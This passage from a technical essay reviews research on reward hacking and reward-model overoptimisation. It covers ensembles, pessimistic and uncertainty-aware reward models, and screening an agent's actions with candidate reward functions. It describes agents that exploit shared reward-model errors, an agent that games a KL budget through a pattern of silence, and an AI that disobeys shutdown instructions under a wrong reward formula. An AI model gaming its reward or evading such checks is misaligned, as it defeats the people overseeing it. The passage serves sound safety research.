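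Best-of-n is also a simple optimiser. The more responses the model writes, the more likely it is that one of them gets a high score because of an error in the reward model. Researchers measure this pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected responses and the model's ordinary ones, which is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 3.2 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) for n = 64 and 8.4 for n = 12,500. As the pressure increases, the reward model's score keeps rising, but the true quality of the selected responses often levels off and then falls, an effect called overoptimisation.

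### First results with ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles prevent overoptimisation. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judgements, which are expensive. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the better one. In some tests, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the labels.

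With members of 44 million parameters and n up to 12,500, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model. With noisy labels, they improved it by up to about 75% (the abstract says 70%). Using the minimum or the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation in either case. Using the mean showed overoptimisation with noisy labels, because one member that greatly overrates a response can raise the average.

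They also used the ensembles to train the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO usually includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its original behaviour. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

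The members' disagreement carried useful information in this setting. When PPO maximised the mean under noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5 times during training, compared with only about 20% with the variance penalty. PPO had therefore been finding responses that some members overrated, and the penalty discouraged this.

Later work has looked for ensembles that need less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one reward model three output layers, and reports that this also counters the decline seen with a single model. It uses only three because, it says, earlier work found no gain from four or five, although Coste and colleagues saw a noticeable gap between three and four members. According to an overview in *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles that give each member its own small set of extra weights (LoRA) resist reward hacking better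 than ensembles that share everything except the output layer.

The labels in Coste and colleagues' experiment make the problem easier than it is in practice. People's preferences contain patterns that several reward models can all learn, such as a slight preference for longer answers, but the experiment's random label errors do not.

### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed between models of the same size. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were to summarise Reddit posts, to write helpful assistant replies, and to summarise news articles without factual errors.

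On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For the largest size on the Reddit task, the average was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models each chose the best of 64 summaries, they made the same choice only 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% if they did not. Accuracy on ordinary test data is therefore a poor guide to how far reward models agree on the responses that an optimiser would pick.

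The next table shows how often the selected response beat an ordinary response from the same language model, according to a larger reward model. Both ensembles use the mean score of five members of the largest size.

| Task | Different pretraining seeds | Different fine-tuning seeds only | Average single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 90.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 81.6% | 80.5% | 77.9% |

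The minimum generally did worse than the mean here. It won 88.3% of the time on Reddit summaries with different pretraining seeds. A second judge, a general-purpose language model that had not seen the comparisons, also preferred the ensembles to single models. But for assistant replies, this judge showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

Reinforcement learning optimised more strongly against the reward models. Using the smallest reward models for assistant replies, Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.025, which let the language model move further from its original behaviour. The average score that the larger reward model gave the replies fell from 1.43 to −0.35 for single models, from 1.50 to 0.04 for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.51 to 1.22 for ensembles with different pretraining seeds. Pretraining diversity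 greatly reduced the decline in this case but did not prevent it.

Some errors appeared in every member. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies in the human data. After training, the share rose to roughly 50% for three of the five members and for the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors. The ensemble gave these outputs high scores because its members did.

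A simple model shows why adding members doesn't solve this. Suppose each member's error on a response is c + dᵢ, where c is the same for every member and dᵢ varies independently around zero with variance v. The mean of k members then has an expected squared error of c² + v/k. If c is 3 and v is 4, the expected squared error is 13 for one member and 9.8 for five, and it never drops below 9. Disagreement measures only v, so it is small whenever the members make the same mistake. An optimiser that is penalised for disagreement can still gain by finding responses with a large c.

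Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves responses into that region, where the ensemble members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) explicitly states the necessary assumption that the expected size of the reward error is at most some increasing function of disagreement among an ensemble's value estimates and disagreement among annotators. A shared error can break this assumption. The paper reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, but this figure comes from small grid worlds with simulated annotators, so it provides little evidence about whether the assumption holds for language models.

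### Training the members to disagree

A more direct approach is to make disagreement part of the training objective. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) argue in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that the members of an ordinary ensemble share a bias towards simple functions, so they all rely on the most obvious feature. Suppose all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass and all the camels on sand. A classifier can label every photograph correctly from the background alone, and every member of an ensemble may do this.

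Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, or heads. Every head must fit the labelled data. The heads must also make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled data from the setting where the developers will use the classifier. Requiring opposite predictions would be a poor substitute, because a head could satisfy it by reversing another head's answer and still rely on the same feature. The training loss is

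Σᵢ (label error of head i) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ (mutual information between heads i and j) + λ₂ Σᵢ (imbalance of head i)

Mutual information measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's, and is zero if they are independent. The last term stops a head from giving the same label to everything. A person then labels the cases on which the heads differ most, and the method keeps the head that does best on them. A screen would keep all the heads, but it could also refer the cases on which they differ most to a person.

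On a standard test with bird photographs, DivDis improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by over 15%. When a misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, DivDis with four new labels beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128. These tests used image and text classifiers, though, whereas an optimiser searches for a reward model's mistakes.

For the file-cleaning agent, the developers could collect unlabelled proposals that resemble B and C. One head might then learn to penalise lost files while another learns to reward them, since g + 10u also fits the examples. If none of the unlabelled proposals changed a shared setting, training would not push the heads to differ on settings. The method therefore depends on developers collecting the right kinds of cases, even if they don't know which are harmful.

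### Searching for a pessimistic reward model

Instead of hoping that one of five members will object, developers can search for a reward model that does. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimise

V_r(best-of-n under r) − V_r(reference policy) + β L(r)

V_r is the average score under r, and L is the comparison loss. The first two terms lower the scores of the responses the current reward model would select, relative to the scores of a reference policy's responses. The last term keeps the model consistent with the trusted comparisons, and a larger β makes the model less pessimistic. After each adjustment, the program selects new responses and repeats.

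The linear program for the any-veto rule does a similar search, but a fixed ensemble contains an objection only if training happened to produce one.

In the file-cleaning case, suppose training starts from R1 and keeps one gigabyte worth one point. The agent would choose B, which scores 8, so training increases the penalty for lost files until B scores below C. Training then lowers C and B in turn until both score below A's 2 and the agent chooses A. The trusted examples don't limit the penalties that lower these scores, but training stops increasing them once A is the top choice. B and C could still score just under 2, and a screen that compared them with doing nothing would let them through.

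On Reddit summaries, Xu and colleagues raised the share of selected responses that beat a human-written summary from 32.0% to 39.2%. Eisenstein and colleagues measured wins against a language model's own responses, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable. Xu and colleagues also trained a language model on the pessimistic reward with PPO and no KL penalty. The model moved far from its original behaviour but still performed well. Their theoretical guarantee applies only to policies that the comparison data cover.

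### Measuring uncertainty without several members

A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to give each response a bell curve of possible rewards, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The training objective averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the curves of both responses in a pair. The uncertainty u of a response is the average overlap between its curve and those of other responses. PPO then maximises μ − λu, where λ sets the weight of the uncertainty penalty.

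This model scored 84.2% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models choose the better response. Ensembles of five scored 84.8% using the mean of their members' rewards, 84.0% using the variance penalty and 82.4% using the minimum, but needed about five times the compute. A single ordinary reward model scored 82.9%. In PPO training, the new model reached a higher peak win rate than the ensembles.

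The results for uncertainty are more relevant to screening. Sun and colleagues scored text in unfamiliar subjects and languages, including mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese. Their model's uncertainty rose on this text, but the ensemble members disagreed about as much as they did on familiar chat data. This supports Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation. However, a change of subject or language is easy to notice, and an optimised response to a familiar question may look much less unusual.

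Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply the idea to best-of-n selection. They train a small network to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for typical responses. The prediction error tends to be larger for unusual responses, so they subtract it from the score:

cautious score = reward − λ × (prediction error)²

This can flag a response that every member of an ensemble would overrate, provided the response is unusual. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when a model with 3 billion parameters wrote 512 responses to each question. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K questions.

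| Test | Reward only | Reward and caution | Caution only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two tests outside the predictor's training data, selection worked better without the reward model, so the improvement on those tests came from avoiding strange responses. Caution should therefore protect less against harmful responses that look ordinary, and it will penalize good responses that look strange.

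### Covering all rewards correlated with a proxy

The last of these methods replaces the ensemble with an infinite set of reward functions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from a proxy, an imperfect reward function that the developers already have. It assumes that the true reward has a known correlation ρ with the proxy on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. The agent then maximises its worst-case value over every reward function with that correlation.

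This needs no sampling, because the worst case has a formula. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy and the proxy averages zero there, the true improvement over the reference policy is at least

ρm − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − m²)

where m is the new policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how differently it distributes its visits. Suppose m = 1 and χ² = 2. The bound is 0.46 if ρ is 0.9, so the new policy must be better than the reference policy. If ρ is 0.5, the bound is −0.37 and the new policy could be worse.

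In five simulated environments, the method achieved better worst-case rewards than an earlier method that optimises one proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy. That comparison tests the choice of penalty, not how the method would perform against a trained ensemble. The bound holds only if the true reward belongs to the set and the new policy takes no actions that the reference policy never takes. If the operator's past clean-ups are the reference policy, B and C fail the second condition, and their worst-case scores have no lower limit.

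### Optimising against a cautious predictor

Many of these methods also use a KL penalty, on the theory that an agent can't do much harm if it behaves almost like a trusted policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this protection is weak when the agent stays close to a prediction of the trusted policy instead of the policy itself.

A careful predictor gives some probability to actions that the trusted person would never take, because limited data can't rule them out. Suppose it gives one such action a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always takes that action diverges from the predictor by log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, which is within a limit of 10. Its divergence from the trusted person is infinite, because that person never takes the action.

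Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any program that imitates people, another program behaves identically until some new kind of event occurs, then maximises reward. Past data can't distinguish the two, so the second program's weight relative to the first depends only on how much extra code it needs. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the agent can switch to the second program's behaviour with only a small KL divergence from the predictor. More training data makes simple new events rarer, but the safe KL limit grows extremely slowly.

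R1 and R2 pose the same problem, except that the agent deliberately looks for situations where the explanations differ and then acts on whichever one permits the highest reward.

An experiment with the language model Mixtral showed part of this. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment, as scored by a small classifier. Mixtral played the student and was also the policy that the agent had to stay close to. An empty reply from the student earned 0.5 out of 1. With a budget of 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral for the conversation, the agent used much of it early on to establish a pattern of silence on both sides. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern used almost none of the remaining budget. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent did the same with moderate success.

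A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply. GPT-3.5 judged the original Mixtral teacher better than the trained one in 84.7% of comparisons at 10 nats and 88.7% at 20. The silent teacher was harmless, and Mixtral only roughly resembles the predictor in the theorem, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it leads to catastrophe.

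Their remedy is to take a set of plausible explanations, chosen by the same rule as I^α, and give each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, rather than the average. If the true explanation is in the set, no action gets a higher probability than the trusted person would give it, so an agent that stays close to this pessimistic predictor stays at least as close to the person. When the explanations disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability.

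Nobody knows how to compute this predictor for a realistic problem. An ensemble could approximate the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse using one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant kinds of explanation. Training five reward models that differ only in their random seeds does not provide such an argument.

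### Testing how far diversity helps

Existing experiments mostly measure whether ensembles improve the average response. For screening, it would be more useful to measure how often at least one member gives a low score to a harmful response optimised to score well across the whole ensemble.

An experiment could measure this on tasks where a program can check for harm, such as file cleaning, where it can count lost files. The training comparisons would contain no lost files, as in the two trusted examples. Researchers would build four ensembles with the same number of members and the same computing budget. The first would vary the fine-tuning seed, the second the pretraining seed, and the third the pretraining data and network design, while the fourth would use diversity training. They would optimise an agent separately against each ensemble, with n rising from 1 into the thousands, and set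 every screen to block the same share of harmless actions.

If greater diversity raised the share of harmful actions that at least one ensemble member objects to close to 100%, and the share stayed there as n increased, building better ensembles could solve the problem of shared errors. If the share levelled off well below that, or fell as n increased, more diversity of these kinds would not be enough. Eisenstein and colleagues' results for the two kinds of seed make the second outcome more likely for ensembles that vary only the seeds. It is less clear what diversity training would achieve, because Lee and colleagues' classifiers were never tested against an optimiser.

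## Whether an adequate reward function is among the candidates

The guarantees for screening assume that the candidate set contains the true reward function. The any-veto rule needs only a slightly weaker assumption, that whenever the true reward function scores an action below the default, at least one candidate does too. A candidate set with this property is adequate.

The main objection to screening is that developers can't tell whether their set of candidate reward functions is adequate. An inadequate set also fails without warning, because the candidates agree on the actions they all get wrong, much as all the members of an ensemble can share an error.

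### An action that no candidate objects to

Suppose the file-cleaning agent proposes action D, which frees 10 GB and deletes one audit log. The log has a backup, so u is 0, and no shared settings change. But the company's auditors need the log to stay where it is, and the true reward function is g − 30l, where l is the number of audit logs deleted. D's true reward is therefore −20. None of the three candidates includes l, so each scores D at 10.

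| Action | R1 | R2 | R3 | True reward | Any-veto rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Passes |
| B | 8 | −2 | 8 | 8 | Blocked |
| C | 5 | 5 | −15 | 5 | Blocked |
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 | −20 | Passes |

The any-veto rule blocks two harmless actions and passes D, the harmful one. Every other way of combining the three scores also passes D. D's posterior mean is 10, its average over the worst 30% is 10, its probability of harm is zero and the candidates' scores have no variance. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action would choose D over the other three. The convex hull method blocks D if g is among its features, but only because neither trusted example freed as much as 10 GB. A version of D that freed 2 GB would have the same features as A, so it would pass.

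As with lost files and changed settings, more examples of the same kind don't help, because l is always 0 in folders without audit logs. If the screen refers only cases on which the candidates disagree, it won't refer D to the operator either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related limit for the easier case in which the true goal is a candidate. If a person's action is best under both the true goal and another goal, seeing that action can't make an observer certain of the true goal, even if the person never makes mistakes.

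The developers could fix this case without finding the exact penalty. Adding g − 40l would make the set adequate, because that function is negative whenever g − 30l is. Adding g − 20l would block D but still allow an action that freed 25 GB and deleted one log, which has a true reward of −5.

### Where the weights go when the truth is missing

Bayesian inference still produces confident answers when the true reward function is not among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent observations, the posterior then concentrates on the theories with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which are those that best predict the observed data. These theories may be far from the truth about actions that the data don't cover.

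Suppose the screen refers B and C to the operator three times each. Both are harmless under g − 30l, and the operator approves them every time. With β = 0.5, R1's weight rises from 0.6 to 0.99. R1's predictions justify the increase, since they have matched the true reward function on every question so far. But R1 is also the least cautious candidate, so the added weight makes the screen more permissive, even though the operator's answers provided no information about logs.

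Inference can even make an adequate set of candidates inadequate. Suppose the developers add R5 = g − 10u − 30l, which objects wherever the true reward function does. R5 treats logs correctly but wrongly penalises lost files. The operator's approval of B has a probability of 0.98 under R1 and 0.27 under R5. The operator's refusal of D has a probability of 0.007 under R1 and almost 1 under R5.

The divergence averages such errors over all the questions. R5's error is 1.2 nats on each question about B, and R1's is 5.0 nats on each question about D. If every question is about B or D, R1 is closer to the data unless at least 19% of the questions are about D. After 18 approvals of B and two refusals of D, the weight of R1 relative to R5 has grown by a factor of about 600,000, even though the operator refused to delete a log both times.

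Requiring exact consistency is no better. The first approval of B removes R5, and the first refusal of D removes the other three candidates. No candidates remain, which at least makes it obvious that something is wrong.

### Missing features and wrong parameters

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated the harm from missing features. In each round, a person who sometimes makes mistakes orders a robot to take one of 10 actions. The robot estimates the person's reward function from all the orders so far and takes the action that scores best under that estimate, even if that means disobeying. Milli and colleagues compared this robot's reward with that of a robot that always obeys.

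A robot that has a correct model and uses the posterior mean never does worse on average than an obedient robot, because it can correct the person's mistakes. Milli and colleagues varied the number of features in the model of a robot that used the single best-fitting reward function. When the model had irrelevant extra features, the robot still did better than the obedient one and eventually gained as much as it would have with the correct model. When the model lacked relevant features, the robot disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than the obedient one. They conclude that including too many features is far better than including too few.

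This supports giving a screen more features. If the developers add l with a weight between −30 and 0, the linear program's lowest score for D is −20, and the any-veto rule blocks it. But the simulation understates the drawbacks of extra features for a screen. It drew new random feature values in every round, so the orders soon made clear which features didn't matter. In the file-cleaning examples, u and s never vary, so an irrelevant feature could keep causing objections indefinitely.

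Developers also have to think of a feature before they can add it by name. Using raw data partly solves this problem. In Lavaland, for example, raw sensor readings let the robot avoid lava without a lava feature.

A wrong rationality parameter β did less damage when the robot used the best-fitting reward function. The noisy choice formula depends on β multiplied by the reward, so the robot compensates for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards, and its choices stay the same. A wrong β can change the choices of a robot that uses the posterior mean, because β also determines how much weight the orders get relative to the prior.

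Other errors can't be corrected by any amount of instruction. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI system tries to maximise a reward function that only a human fully knows. In its example, the system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ and tells the system what to do. But in 10% of cases, a programming error gives the system the formula 2 + 52θ instead, which values the risky action above the safe one whatever θ is.

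With the wrong formula, the risky action looks better for both values of θ, so the system takes it whatever the human says. In the 5% of cases where θ is 1, the result is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected value is negative under every human strategy. The system's uncertainty about θ doesn't help, because both values lead to the same wrong choice. The three candidates' agreement on D doesn't help for the same reason.

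Carey finds that adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the system treats it as one more piece of evidence about θ. Hard-coding the system to obey the instruction raises the achievable expected value to 0.9, if the system can't avoid the situations in which the instruction works. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that developers can verify separately. By the same reasoning, operators who use a screen need a way to stop the agent without relying on the candidates' scores.

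### Noticing that no candidate fits

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, fits a reward function to that order alone. The ordered action should nearly always be the best one under the fitted function, because most orders are the best choice under some reward function. If another action is often better, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In the simulation, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

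Carey gives a counterexample in which such a test fails completely. A human repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the system's model treats the two as one action. The model still predicts the human's choices perfectly. After the test period, the system performs that action itself and gets the worse version every time.

The file-cleaning agent has this problem with D, which has the same values of g, u and s as a clean-up that frees 10 GB of ordinary backed-up files. If the operator always does the ordinary clean-up and leaves the log alone, the system records a choice of (10, 0, 0), which looks like evidence in favour of D, and no statistical test on those records can reveal the mistake.

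Even if a refusal of D reaches the system, ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't change the weights. With β = 0.5, R1, R2 and R3 all give the refusal the same probability, 0.7%, so the weights stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) identifies the general problem that standard methods use a person's behaviour to decide which candidate is correct without checking whether any of them is.

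Their remedy is to estimate β from the behaviour instead of fixing it in advance. If a person seems to act at random under every candidate, they probably care about something the candidates leave out. After the refusal of D, the best estimate is β = 0, because any positive value makes the refusal less likely than a coin flip. The system can then stop and ask for help, or decline to learn from that answer. This works only if the reward functions share a fixed scale, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β.

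In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's candidate reward functions used three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

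| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct candidate |
| Avoid their own body | No | Low confidence in every candidate |
| Avoid their own body, from another starting position | No | Some demonstrations also avoided the laptop, and these gave high confidence that the laptop was the reason |
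| Stay close to the table | Yes | Single demonstrations could be unclear, but all 12 together identified the correct candidate |

The test missed the problem when the absent feature was correlated with one the robot knew. The same could happen with audit logs if most of them were in folders with shared settings. The operator's refusals would then look like support for R3, nothing would indicate a missing feature, and the screen would still pass D, which changes no settings. The table task shows that low confidence can also mean that people find a goal hard to demonstrate.

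In the 2018 paper, people corrected the robot arm by pushing it while it moved. The method compares the effort of a push with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the push took much more effort than that, the person was probably trying to change something else, so the robot learns less from it.

In a study with 12 people and four tasks, two of the tasks required a feature that the robot lacked. On those two, the method ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every push, and there was no significant difference on the other two. Participants reported less unintended learning, but not that the robot completed the tasks or understood them any better. The robot avoided learning something false, but it still couldn't learn what participants wanted. The researchers also fitted the detector to pushes they had labelled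 as relevant or irrelevant, and developers won't have such labels for a feature nobody has thought of.

### A candidate for everything else

The corrections method includes a variable for whether any known feature explains a push, which works like an extra "none of the above" candidate. A screen could include such a candidate too, but the candidate would need to score actions as well as discount evidence.

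One possibility is R0 = g − 100n, where n is the number of deleted items of a kind that appears in no trusted example. R0 gives D a score of −90 if the world model can distinguish a log from an ordinary file. Under the any-veto rule, R0 then blocks D, but it also blocks the first deletion of any harmless new file type if that deletion frees less than 100 GB.

Giving R0 a small weight doesn't solve this. If R0 gets 0.05 and the other candidates share the rest, D's posterior mean is 5 and its probability of harm is 5%, so it passes both of those rules. Its average over the worst 30% is about −6.7, so that rule blocks it. But a harmless deletion of one new file that frees 10 GB gets the same results, so that rule blocks it too. A catch-all candidate can flag unfamiliar situations but can't distinguish dangerous ones from harmless ones.

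Adding features to the candidate reward functions makes an inadequate set less likely but also harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues point out that as the set becomes more expressive, some candidate is likely to explain each individual action, so a missing feature looks like slight noise. Only a lot of varied input can show that no single candidate explains everything.

### Whether the guarantee fails all at once

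*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* applies the objection to the harm bound by Bengio and colleagues. It is a weak source, a forum post that LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against text written with language models, but its claims can be checked against the mathematics. According to the post, the bound gives no protection, even approximate, if the true theory is missing from the set of candidates. The post also calls the guarantee circular, because checking that the set contains an adequate theory would require solving the safety problem first.

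The first claim is correct for D. Under all three candidates, the probability of harm is 0, while the true probability is 1. Bengio and colleagues describe convergence to the closest theories, which is a fallback for prediction but doesn't limit harm.

In other cases, part of the guarantee survives. Let c be a candidate that predicts at least as much harm as the missing true theory t. After data z, the weight of c is

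p_c × [P_c(z) / P_t(z)] × [P_t(z) / M(z)]

where p_c is its prior weight and M(z) is the average probability that the candidates gave the data, weighted by their priors. By Ville's inequality, the last factor stays above δ forever with a probability of at least 1 − δ, whether or not t is in the set. If the middle factor never falls below some number k, the weight of c never falls below kδ times its prior. Candidate c then keeps its veto if α is smaller than that.

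The guarantee weakens gradually if a cautious candidate predicts the data nearly as well as the true reward function does. For g − 40l, k stays very close to 1 as long as the operator approves B and C and refuses D. For R5, each approval of B multiplies k by 0.27, so the guarantee soon offers almost no protection.

The charge of circularity is too strong. A candidate that vetoes every action makes any set adequate under the any-veto rule, and developers can add it without knowing anything about audit logs. But the agent could then do nothing, so the difficulty is keeping the set adequate while allowing useful work. That requires knowing which actions are harmless. Developers may know this for a disk cleaner, but the post's argument is stronger for an agent with open-ended tasks.

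The post also objects that the proofs need a countable set of theories. This matters less in practice, because any collection of theories that a computer could write out is countable.

Partial theories could avoid the need for one model that is right about the whole world, but Bengio and colleagues have no bound for them yet. A partial theory might consist only of the claim that auditors need their logs, which is enough reason to object to D. The operator's approval of B would not count against this theory, as it does against R5, because the theory makes no prediction about B.

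They also discuss candidates written in ordinary language. A rule such as "do not destroy records that other people rely on" could cover audit logs even if nobody had defined l. Labelling enough examples of each rule by hand would be impractical, so they propose training a system to interpret the rules. For D, that system would have to recognise the log as a record that people rely on, and the world model's output would have to show that a log is among the deleted files.

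### What data can settle about new situations

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how well an agent's past choices predict its choices in a new environment. It assumes that observers know what the agent is trying to maximise but not its model of cause and effect. In screening, the world model is usually known and the reward function is unknown, so the paper's results apply only by analogy.

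In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Two causal models fit all the data on blood pressure and outcomes exactly. The hospital then considers patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. For these patients, one model predicts a good outcome in 80% of cases with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. The other predicts 40% with treatment 1 and 80% with treatment 0. More data from the original patients can't show which model the AI uses, so observers can't predict which treatment it will choose for the new patients.

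Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can sometimes rule out a choice if they know exactly how the environment will change. In this example, they would need to know the level at which the drug fixes blood pressure. Data on many patients who already had that level would help, and data from several environments can narrow the possibilities further. But if observers know only that something about blood pressure will change, they can't rule out any choice, however much data they have.

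Partial information about the new environment helps but may not be enough. In another version of the example, the hospital treats older patients, and the share with high blood pressure rises from 40% to 90%. Even with this figure, Bellot and colleagues' bounds rule out neither treatment.

For the file-cleaning agent, the analogy suggests that a few varied examples, such as clean-ups in folders where the operator could have deleted a log but didn't, would be more useful than many similar ones. The developers would still have to record logs as distinct from ordinary files.

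### Testing whether a set is wide enough

In the most direct test, developers find pairs of actions with identical recorded features and ask operators whether both are acceptable. D and an ordinary 10 GB clean-up form such a pair. If the operators accept one and refuse the other, the features leave out something important, even if nobody yet knows what it is. Unlike a test of predictive accuracy, this test can reveal the merged actions in Carey's counterexample.

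Developers should also have people review a random sample of the actions that pass the screen, including those on which all the candidates agree. If one accepted action in 100 resembles D, 299 random reviews give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding rarer kinds of harm takes proportionately more reviews.

In a third test, the developers delete a feature they already know about, u, along with every candidate that depends on it, and check whether the remaining set still rejects B. The file-cleaning set fails in a trial where lost files really are harmful, because R1 and R3 both score B at 8. This failure is a reason to expect the set to miss other kinds of harm that nobody has listed.

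People who didn't build the set can extend this test by proposing new kinds of harm after the developers have fixed the candidates. If 59 kinds, drawn at random from a larger collection, all produce an objection, developers can be 95% confident that the set misses less than 5% of that collection. But an agent that searches for high scores may find harms outside the collection, so developers would also need a simulator that measures true harm and a program that searches it for harmful actions the screen accepts. They would need to repeat the search after each update to the weights, since an update can remove the only candidate that objects, as happened to R5. The set would be wide enough for that simulator if the search kept finding almost nothing as it was given more computing power.

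## Whether the examples and the weights are biased

A good candidate reward function in the set helps only if it can still affect the result of the screening. A mistaken example can exclude it, and a wrong model of the people who supplied the examples can reduce its weight to almost nothing.

### One careless example

Suppose R2 = g − 10u is the true reward function, so B is harmful. An operator has to choose between freeing 2 GB safely and freeing 3 GB but losing one file that has no backup. The operator is in a hurry and chooses the 3 GB, and the developers add this choice to the trusted examples.

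Under R2, the chosen option scores −7 and the other scores 2. The noisy choice formula with β = 1 gives this choice a probability of 0.012%. Under R1 and R3, the chosen option scores one point higher than the other, so its probability is 73%. R2's weight therefore falls from 30% to about 0.007%, and B passes a screen that limits the probability of harm to 20%.

The formula treats serious mistakes as far rarer than minor ones, but an inattentive operator may make both equally often. The developers can allow for this by assuming that the operator picks at random 5% of the time. The mistake then has a probability of about 2.5% under R2. R2 keeps a weight of about 1.5%, and B still passes. To keep R2's weight at 20%, the developers would have to assume that the operator picks at random about two-thirds of the time.

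The other screening methods do no better with this example.

| Method | Effect of the careless example | B |
|---|---|---|
| Any veto among R1, R2 and R3, with exact consistency | Removes R2 | Passes |
| Linear program with one point per gigabyte | Limits the penalty to 1 point per lost file, so B scores at least 7 | Passes |
| Convex hull, ignoring space freed | Treats losing one file as safe | Passes |
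| Limited veto with α = 0.05 | R2 loses its veto, even if 5% of choices are random | Passes |

The theorem behind the limited veto guarantees that such a large loss of weight is unlikely only if the model of the operator is right. Under R2 and the noisy choice formula, this mistake happens about once in 8,100 such choices, but an operator who picks at random 5% of the time makes it about once in 40.

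Later evidence can raise R2's weight again. If the operator refuses B once, the weight rises to 16% under the original formula and to 34% under the version with random choices, and either is enough to block B. But B passes the screen until then, so a screen that refers only blocked actions won't refer B to anyone.

### When the model of choice is wrong

More data of the same kind may not correct the error. Suppose the developers see this choice an unlimited number of times, and the operator follows R2 but picks at random 5% of the time, and so takes the safe option in 97.5% of cases. With β = 1 and one point per gigabyte, the noisy choice formula implies a gap of 3.7 points between the options instead of nine, so the fitted penalty is 4.7 points per lost file instead of 10. The fitted reward function still correctly ranks the safe option higher, but it scores B at 3.3, and B passes.

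In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors of this kind matter when data are unlimited. They asked what the learned reward function would still have in common with the true one if the learner assumed the wrong model of the person's behaviour.

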